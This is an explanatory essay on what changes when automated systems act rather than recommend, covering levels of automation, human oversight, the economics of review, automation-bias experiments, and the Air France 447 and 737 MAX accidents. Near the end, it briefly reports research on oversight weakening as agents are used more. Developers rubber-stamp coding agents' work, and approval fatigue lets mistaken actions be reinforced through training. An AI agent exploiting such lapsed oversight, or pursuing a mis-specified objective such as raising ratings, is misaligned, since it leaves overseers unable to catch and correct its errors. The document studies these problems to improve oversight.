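# When automated systems move from recommending to acting: accountability, oversight and training

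## What changes when a system acts instead of recommending

In delegation to an automated system, a machine or program itself acts, within authority that a person or organisation has given it. In the more familiar arrangement, decision support, a program makes a recommendation that changes nothing until a person acts on it. Engineers have studied the move from decision support to delegation since the 1970s, in undersea robots, aircraft and power plants. The same move now involves software agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, accounts and payment systems. In September 2026 Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, called the two kinds of system assistive and agentic. An assistive system leaves the action under a person's direct control, whereas an agentic one acts on the person's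 behalf, often in the background while they do something else.

At a hypothetical mail-order shop, a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. When the shop first installs its refund software, the software suggests a refund, and a clerk reads the case, decides, and makes the payment. A year later, the software prepares the payment and the clerk presses a button to send it. Then the shop changes the setting so that the payment goes out after an hour unless the clerk stops it. Eventually, the software pays any refund of up to $100 immediately, and no clerk sees it.

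### Levels and stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation for arrangements like these in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale runs from level 1, where a person does the whole job without help, to level 10, where the computer does all of it without taking account of any person. The shop's four settings fall in the middle of the scale, which later authors usually print in condensed form.

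| Setting of the refund software | Level | What the clerk does | Her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a refund | 4 | Decides and pays | In the loop |
| Prepares a payment for approval | 5 | Approves or refuses each payment | In the loop |
| Pays after an hour unless vetoed | 6 | Watches, and can stop a payment | On the loop |
| Pays alone up to $100 | 7 or higher | Sets limits beforehand, inspects records afterwards | Over the loop |

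Above level 6, the levels differ in what the software tells people. At level 7 it reports every payment it has made, at level 8 it reports when someone asks, and at level 9 it reports only when its own criteria require it.

The largest change for the shop comes between levels 5 and 6, when the software stops waiting for the clerk's approval and issues each refund unless she vetoes it. Suppose she is ill for a day. At level 5, a queue of unpaid customers builds up and somebody notices. At level 6, every refund goes out, including the wrong ones, and nothing looks unusual. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes reversibility among the properties that should govern how much authority to hand over. It contrasts drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. The shop can discard a draft refund without losing money,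 but it may never recover a payment.

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the view, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale came with no guidance for designers on how to use it, but according to the book, the original report did not present it as a design guide. The manager can therefore use a level number to describe the shop's arrangement, but not to decide which arrangement to choose.

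A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the software has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. For the broken lamp, acquiring information means collecting the customer's message, her photograph and the delivery record. Analysing it means estimating whether the lamp broke on the way. Selecting a decision means choosing between a full refund, a replacement and a refusal, and carrying it out means moving the money.

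All four of the shop's settings automate collecting and analysing to the same degree, and they differ only in who selects and who pays. The software may judge broken lamps equally well or badly in all four, but the settings change how far a mistake gets before a person sees it. The shop can also automate payment completely without delegating any judgement, if the clerk decides every case and the software only transfers the money. A fault in the earliest stage can get past a reviewer in a later one. If the delivery record is wrong, the suggestion will look right to the clerk who checks it against that record.

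### The supervisor's work

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) compares a decision aid to an organisation's research staff, which answers questions and gives advice, and an automatic controller to its command staff, which gets things done. Its examples of decision aids are programs for medical diagnosis and geological prospecting. When a computer between the person and the process handles the moment-to-moment control, the person's job becomes what engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines this as setting the starting conditions for the computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it.

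Sheridan usually divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. His lists vary a little, and the 1984 paper has six items, with a separate one for discovering that the automation has failed or finished. In the shop, the manager plans when she decides which complaints deserve a refund and how large a payment she will let the software make. She teaches when she turns those decisions into settings and instructions. She monitors when she watches the payments go out, and intervenes when she blocks one or switches the software off. She learns when she reads the month's complaints and losses and changes the rules.

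Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use Sheridan's framework to argue that as software does more, planning, teaching and learning become the main part of the supervisor's job, while monitoring becomes less and less feasible. If a shop's software issues refunds, a person who watched every payment closely enough to judge it would be redoing the work, and the shop would lose the time it had hoped to save. Experiments with human monitors have also found that attention drifts during long periods of watching.

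Managers have more planning to do when a system acts, because they must make judgements earlier. If a wedding guest bought a lamp and the bride reports it broken, a clerk can decide whom to pay when the case comes up, without a policy on wedding presents. Software that pays on its own needs an answer before the first such case arrives. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can usually rely on a human subordinate to have absorbed what the organisation cares about, and can ask him whether he sees why something matters. They doubt that either works reliably with an AI agent, so the manager must state the reasons for her rules explicitly and in advance. Managers also have to put more work into learning from past cases, because once nobody handles cases individually, the records are the shop's main source of knowledge about them.

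The day-to-day job left to human operators can be an odd one. The National Research Council chapter *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Sheridan's *Automation* listed aspects of what he called the alienation of such workers, including the loss of skills, misplaced trust, and the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility".

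The three positions in the table's last column describe when a person influences the system. A person in the loop approves each act, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person over the loop sets limits beforehand and inspects afterwards. Baum and colleagues develop the over-the-loop position most fully and call it anticipatory oversight. The person in charge writes rules, constraints and values for the agent, along with escalation conditions, which require the agent to stop and hand the case to someone. The shop might require a clerk for any claim above $100, for a customer's third claim in a month, and for any case in which the software's estimate is too uncertain. Escalation puts a person back in the loop for selected cases, so a shop can use more than one position at once.

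Baum and colleagues also divide the ways such an arrangement can fail into failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. With the refund software, specification might fail because the manager forgets about gift cards, and translation because whoever configures the software enters her rule wrongly. In a compliance failure, the software might make payments that a correctly entered rule doesn't allow. In an inspection failure, the monthly report might be too coarse for her to notice that the software broke the rule. Each failure points to a different person or component to correct. Their account is philosophical, however, and cannot establish how well real managers foresee the cases their rules ought to cover.

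### Authority, and who answers for its use

Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability are often confused in everyday speech, but they have separate meanings here. Authority is the right to decide or act. The owner gives the manager authority over refunds, and the manager gives the software authority to pay up to $100. She can revoke the software's authority, and Mateescu treats this power as one requirement of legitimate delegation. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task goes well, and the manager has it before any refund goes out. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept its consequences. When the shop has paid for forty lamps that were never broken, the owner asks the manager why, and her bonus may depend on the answer. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty for harm. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund may have a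 legal claim against the company, whether or not the owner blames the manager.

When the clerk decides and pays, the same person has the authority, has looked at the case, and can explain what she did. Once the software pays alone, it has authority over the single payment, while the manager is accountable for a payment she has never seen. Tomašev and colleagues therefore insist that delegation must assign authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as divide up the work. Mateescu makes a similar point about human organisations, where delegation redistributes responsibility but doesn't remove it.

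*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people can hold the two when one is better informed than the other. A boss who knows much less about a case than her subordinate may do best to approve what he recommends, which gives him real authority over the decision even though she keeps the right to refuse.

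A clerk who approves refunds prepared by software can end up with little real control over them. If 400 refunds arrive each day and a proper check takes three minutes, she can properly check 160 in eight hours. To clear all 400, she has 72 seconds for each, and the software has already processed the file while she has not yet read it. If she approves every one, the shop makes the same payments it would have made without her. The software's recommendations are then in effect decisions, even though she still has the formal authority to reject them.

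A high acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because a clerk who studies every case and finds the software right every time also accepts everything, and she is still deciding. Whether she is deciding depends on what she would have done with a wrong suggestion. Philosophers use the same kind of test for machines. Baum and colleagues explain that a system "tracks" a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The manager can test the clerk by slipping twenty wrong refunds into the queue. A clerk who stops twelve of them has real authority over many of the cases that matter, while one who stops two has very little.

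Economists usually worry that a subordinate given delegated work will pursue his own interests. Tomašev and colleagues hold that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that their designers may give them an imperfect or incomplete objective. For example, refund software that a supplier has tuned to raise customer ratings will tend to pay doubtful claims, because people who get money back leave good ratings. If the shop's clerk approves whatever the software prepares, the supplier's choice of objective determines which refunds the shop pays.

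### What a review costs and what it saves

Firms delegate largely because checking is expensive, and a short calculation shows when it is worth the money. Let *p* be the share of refunds that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from one uncaught error and *R* the cost of one review. Reviewing a refund before payment pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

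The average loss that a review prevents is the error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches times the cost of an error. Suppose the software errs in 1% of cases, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and the three minutes she spends on each case cost $1.50. Review then saves money only if an error would cost more than $1.50 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $250. If she catches only 10% of the errors, the threshold rises to $1,500.

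On an ordinary day, the shop handles 400 refunds of $60 each, and the software gets four of them wrong. Without review, the shop loses $240 to these errors. Reviewing every refund costs $600, and the reviewers catch 2.4 of the errors on average, which saves $144 but still leaves a loss of $96. A manager who counts only these sums will let the software pay small refunds without review, and her $100 limit is cautious on these figures.

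As software improves, the case for letting it act without review gets stronger. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the reviewer still catches 60% of errors, review pays only above $2,500. Faster review may not help much. A clerk who spends thirty seconds on a case instead of three minutes costs 25 cents, but if she then catches only 10% of errors, the threshold at a 1% error rate is still $250. Tomašev and colleagues observe that high-consequence tasks can require so much monitoring that a human worker is cheaper. A shop that refunds $8,000 pianos might do better to have a person handle those refunds from the start.

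The inequality treats errors as independent, but software errors often share a cause. A shop with four wrong refunds every day has an average error rate of 1%, and so does a shop with ninety-nine perfect days and one on which a faulty update makes all 400 refunds wrong. That one day costs $24,000, although no single payment comes near the $100 limit. Catching one of the first errors would have saved far more than $60, because it would have led the manager to the rest. Checking a small random sample can therefore be worthwhile even where checking every refund is not, and a cap on the day's total guards against large losses from many small payments, which a cap on each payment misses.

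Customers also react to the rules. Once people learn that claims under $100 are approved without anyone reading them, dishonest people will file claims for $99, and the error rate will rise above 1%.

Some losses fall on people other than the business using the software. Suppose the software wrongly marks an honest customer as a fraudster and passes her name to other shops. This costs her $400 in refused orders and lost time, and costs the shop $20 in future custom. At the same rates as before, a review saves the shop 12 cents and the customer $2.40 on average. The review costs $1.50, so it is worth doing for the two together, but the shop has no financial reason to do it. A duty to compensate the customer would make her $400 loss a cost to the shop, which is one of the arguments for liability.

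The inequality also treats *c* as fixed, although the reviewer's skill depends partly on how much refund work she still does. Mateescu lists preserving people's practical capacities as a condition of legitimate delegation, because people keep their judgement by staying involved, and repeated delegation may reduce that involvement. A clerk who has not settled a claim in two years may catch fewer errors than she used to, so her manager may be relying on an outdated value of *c*.

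She may well have no figure. The shop's accounts include wages and refund totals, and an audit can estimate the error rate. But an error that a reviewer misses is usually discovered only if someone complains, and a customer who received $60 too much seldom does.

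## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Experiments can measure the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which is missing from the shop's accounts and is the *c* of the refund calculation. The experimenter plants the errors and so knows how many there are. Psychologists have run such experiments with simulated engines, cockpits and baggage scans. Several of the ideas they tested appear together in a five-page 1983 paper about the control rooms of industrial plants.

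### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how a designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has two jobs, which are to watch the automatic controls and to take over when they fail. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice and information that both jobs require.

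An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how far to turn a control, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may perform like a novice again. If the readings swing after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant or his own handling is at fault. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Researchers have since studied this loss of skill in airline pilots and in doctors who perform endoscopies.

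Supervising an automated system also weakens an operator's knowledge of the process. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the experience of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack that experience. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act quickly when an alarm sounds does not have that time.

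Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, even a tireless operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

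Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Because simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She favoured automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply. She also warned that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. In the refund shop, better software could make it more expensive to keep a competent reviewer. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, contains no experiment, and its evidence comes mostly from process control and flight decks.

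### Missed failures and wrong advice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simulated flight task. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the variable system detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those with a constant system.

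This is usually called complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. The second experiment suggests that the cause was divided attention rather than laziness. People who had only the gauges to watch monitored them well, while participants with three tasks seem to have focused on the two that visibly needed attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, describes a similar pattern in which drivers who turn to other tasks become less aware of the situation than they would be when driving manually. A clerk who reviews automated refunds between telephone calls is in the same position, and her employer may have automated the refunds so that she could answer the telephone.

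In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), eighty students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, half of them with advice from an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, whereas students without an aid responded to 97% of those events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always correct. The term "automation bias" covers both missing events that a system does not flag and following its advice against other evidence.

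These percentages come only from the events on which the aid failed. A good aid may still reduce total errors, because it is right about all the other events. But the experiment shows that people with an aid can perform worse on some cases than people without one. For example, a refund clerk whose screen marks suspicious claims in red may look less closely at an unmarked claim than a clerk without this aid.

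People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures did, they missed 30% and stopped looking sooner. In the refund calculation, if 1% of cases contain errors and a review costs $1.50, a 93% catch rate makes review worthwhile when an uncaught error costs more than about $161. At a 70% catch rate, the threshold rises to about $214. These figures will not carry over exactly, because reading a complaint differs from searching a picture. But a manager who tests reviewers on a set full of errors will probably overestimate how many they catch on an ordinary day.

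### Taking over

In Bainbridge's account, a supervisor must catch a failure and then take over the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the takeover with a navigation task in which participants made decisions with differing amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had left more of the work to it took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is going on in the task and what it implies. Participants who had kept part of the decision lost less speed and situation awareness than those who had handed it over entirely.

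The out-of-the-loop problem is slow or poor takeover by a person who has been watching a system instead of doing the task. Skill loss is unlikely to explain it in laboratory experiments, because a session is too short for a skill to decay much. Endsley and Kiris attributed their participants' loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. The participants had seen the information but had done less with it.

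### Pooling eighteen experiments

Later experiments gave mixed results. Some found that more automation helped on ordinary trials and hurt when it failed, others found no such harm, and a few favoured a middle level. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the expected pattern with a saying about trees: "the higher they are, the harder they fall." In 2014, three of them and another colleague had pooled eighteen experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, to find out whether the pattern holds.

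Every study in the meta-analysis compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, or if it extended to a later stage. This definition puts systems in order but does not measure how much they differ. It also cannot rank a system that automates analysis heavily against one that automates decisions lightly, although none of the eighteen studies compared such systems.

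Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were. The meta-analysts therefore ranked the conditions within each study, and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed to a statistically significant degree. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Without ties, it is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scores higher, and *D* the number in which it scores lower. A study with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If performance improves at each step, tau is +1, and if it gets worse at each step, tau is −1. Two improvements and one decline give +0.33. Ties need a correction: if the most automated condition beats two others that do not differ, tau is 0.82.

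Averaged across the studies, the results were these:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance when the system worked and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure. Eight of the nine studies that measured both found a more favourable relation with routine performance than with takeover, and the ninth found no relation with either. The meta-analysts also concluded that no medium level avoids this trade-off, since each increase in automation appears to improve routine performance at some risk to takeover. This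 contradicts the advice, encouraged by Endsley and Kiris's results, that a medium degree of automation is best.

The evidence for the harm to takeover and situation awareness is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The *p* values come from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double them to about 0.06 for takeover and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The analysis also used ranks, so it can show that takeover gets worse but not by how much. A half-second delay and a complete failure to respond can produce the same tau.

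Six of the studies compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that helps to select an action. In these studies, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for takeover. The meta-analysts' explanation is that people remember and understand better what they have worked out for themselves. A person who chooses each action has to know the state of the system, and still knows it when the automation stops.

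In the refund shop, this boundary comes before the software can issue refunds. If the software only estimates how likely it is that the lamp broke in transit, the clerk still chooses the remedy. Once it suggests a refund, it makes part of that choice, even though the clerk still makes the payment. Letting the software issue refunds itself changes who can stop a mistake, but if the six studies are right, the clerk's ability to take over starts to decline earlier, when the software begins to recommend.

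However, the −0.90 should be read with caution, because only two of the six studies measured takeover after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysts worked on both. The meta-analysts also looked at this boundary only after seeing the other results, so their finding is better treated as a hypothesis with some support than as an established threshold. They advise that where takeover matters, people should keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out.

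### The dispute over trained operators

Fourteen of the eighteen experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found little sign of the trade-off in them. They accepted the meta-analysis as a guide to simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but not to work in a power station or a cockpit.

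These four studies can't settle the matter. Only one measured takeover after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect of automation. Two were very small, one with six participants in all and another with three for each level of automation. Studies that small can reliably detect only very large effects.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and three times with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. During each run a valve failed to close. The crews handled the fault no worse with more automation, but their workload did not fall as expected. Their situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the meta-analysis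 predicts that it would fall.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The meta-analysis concerns people whose automation breaks down or misleads them. In the simulator, the valve broke while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. This is a serious objection to the experiment as a test of the trade-off. It matters less for the experiment's practical value, because operators are there partly to handle plant faults that occur while the automation keeps running.

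They also objected to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire on which operators rated the importance of process readings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews filled in the questionnaire at the end of each run, by which time they might have worked out what had happened, so their answers are weak evidence of how quickly they noticed. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the fault. All four runs involved a valve that stayed open, so the crews had reason to expect trouble after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so their results cannot be used to compare gains in normal operation with losses at failure.

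The crews' opinions fit the trade-off better than their performance did. Their ratings of out-of-the-loop problems worsened reliably as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight. But ratings can be wrong, and people may report that watching is uncomfortable even when they perform no worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied the same year in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They addressed each of the five objections and maintained that designers lack evidence for the trade-off in complex work. Wickens and colleagues called the question open and pointed to aviation accident reports, which often cite lost awareness as a possible cause. But these reports cover flights that went wrong, so they cannot show how often pilots took over successfully.

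Other evidence from complex work shows the benefits of automation more clearly than its drawbacks. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. also thought that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit at lower cost.

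Jamieson and Skraaning had a broader complaint, which their experiment neither proves nor depends on. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list control-room experiments going back to 1997 and say that two decades of such work persuaded them that levels of automation predict very little. They mention several airlines that had trained pilots to use fixed levels and then gave them up, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. A level describes the refund shop well because the shop has one program and one kind of payment, but it would be harder to assign a level to a business with a dozen programs that act on one another's results.

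The studies on the two sides also differ in how their participants were trained. Licensed operators train for faults, while none of the eighteen experiments in the meta-analysis let participants experience automation failures during training. Other experiments have found that such practice changes how people use automated aids. The simulator crews may have done well because they were experts, because they worked in teams, because their aid kept working, or because eight crews were too few to show a decline. A new experiment could separate these explanations by having the procedure system itself give a trained crew one wrong instruction when they had no reason to expect it.

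### Language models and software agents

Bainbridge's operator supervised a process with known target values, but a person who supervises a software agent often has no such standard, since a long report or a piece of code can be right in many ways. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that her irony now applies to these agents, in that people become less able to oversee agents the more they use them. Their article is a position paper based on other people's studies.

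Experienced developers who supervised coding agents showed some behaviour that closely resembles automation bias. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and are often harmless. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake, because the developer's check then gives no warning. Experts also relied too much on AI in areas slightly outside their expertise, for example when a developer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

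Mitchell and colleagues describe developers so distant from the code that they struggled to fix even simple problems, as one would expect from the out-of-the-loop experiments. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. These people are usually using the agent to do a job of their own, so their attention is divided, as it was for Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants who had to steer and manage fuel.

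Developers' accounts of their own work resemble the findings of the 1990s experiments but do not yet replicate them. The experimenters knew every failure in advance, so they could report that people caught 33% or 59% of them. No such figure can be calculated from the developers' accounts, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. That may be relevant to how much mental work the writers did, but it does not measure whether they would have noticed a mistake in the text.

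Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, which can include people's responses to an agent. If someone who has stopped reading what they approve accepts a mistaken action, the approval counts as evidence that the action was right, and training on it can make the agent's next version more likely to repeat the mistake.

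## Airline pilots and the autopilot

An airliner's automation both recommends and acts. The flight director draws bars on each pilot's main display to show how far to raise the nose or bank the wings, but the aircraft does not respond until a pilot moves the controls. The autopilot moves the controls itself, the autothrust sets engine power, and a flight management computer steers along the route the crew entered before departure. On a long flight, the pilots spend most of their time choosing settings, watching instruments and talking to air traffic controllers, so they are supervisors in Sheridan's sense.

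The law still treats airline pilots as the people flying. In the United States, federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. *Who's the Boss*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, compares this power to that of a sailing ship's captain and notes that in an emergency it lets the pilot break the flight rules. International standards also give the pilot in command the final say. These rules give pilots formal authority, but how much real authority they have depends on what they know about the aircraft when the automation fails or works against them.

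### Air France 447

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. It crashed into the Atlantic that night, and searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, reconstructs what happened. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The copilot in the left seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring.

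Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight control computers also switched from "normal law", in which they prevent a stall even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back, to a form of "alternate law" without that protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

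| Time (UTC) | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and then autothrust disconnect | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose sharply |
| 2:10:16 | Speed displays are wrong; the aircraft is climbing | The monitoring pilot announces that they have lost the speeds, but neither pilot calls for the procedure |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again; altitude is about 37,000 ft | The monitoring pilot has noticed the climb and asked for a descent; the pilot flying lowers the nose too little |
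| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins; the climb ends near 38,000 ft | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose; nobody mentions the warning |
| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is at about 35,000 ft, falling at 10,000 ft a minute | The captain returns, and the copilots tell him they have lost control |
| 2:14:28 | It hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up | Nobody has identified the stall |

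During the original fault, none of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and the pitch control in alternate law would have held the aircraft nearly level without pilot input. The investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

The computers had detected the sudden drop in several measured speeds, using a check designed for blocked probes. But the cockpit messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law, and not the cause, unreliable airspeed. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. The monitoring pilot read the messages aloud while the aircraft climbed, because he had been trained to look there for an explanation.

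The flight director may have made things worse. Its bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared several times without any action by the crew, and at times they indicated that the nose should go up. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying followed them. If he did, this was automation bias caused by a system that only made recommendations. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether he followed the bars, because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

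The stall warning was also confusing. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he then raised the nose, which stopped the warning.

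#### What the training had left out

Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. At cruising altitude, the wing's normal angle to the airflow is much closer to the angle that sets off the warning.

Both pilots had practised a loss of airspeed information in a simulator a few months earlier. In that session the speed readings disagreed but no failure messages appeared, whereas the real fault produced a stream of them. The training also could not reproduce the shock of an unexpected failure at night, because the pilots knew roughly what the instructor had planned. No rule required teamwork training for two copilots left in charge while the captain rested.

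Earlier incidents suggest that a different pair of pilots would still have been in danger. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to apply the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Most of them came to no harm because they disturbed the flight path less. Airbus, Air France and the authorities knew about the icing but considered the risk under control because a procedure existed. They had not studied whether crews used it. The first Air France aircraft received replacement probes on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

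The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, so the French courts had to. In 2023, a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the presiding judge faulted the lower court for ignoring "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The appeal court held both companies "solely and entirely responsible".

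That goes further than the BEA, which included the pilots' inputs among the causes. But the BEA's account of the training supports the court's view that the companies' decisions contributed to those inputs. It is also a reason not to treat the crew as a "moral crumple zone", the human part of a system that takes the blame when the system fails. France's airline pilots' union welcomed the verdict for a similar reason (WTOP News, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing*, 2026).

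Both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions may not stand. The court fined each the maximum of €225,000, a few minutes of either company's revenue according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). A fine that small gives a manufacturer almost no financial reason to spend more on training, though a conviction may damage its reputation.

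### The 737 MAX

Unlike the Airbus automation, which stopped and left the pilots to fly, an automated system on two Boeing 737 MAX flights kept acting while the pilots tried to counteract it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the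 nose down. Pilots could reverse each movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air crew therefore had final authority over an aircraft with a powerful system they had never heard of. The captain countered it more than twenty times before handing control to his first officer, who countered it less strongly. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, a step in an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. A crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had done this on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

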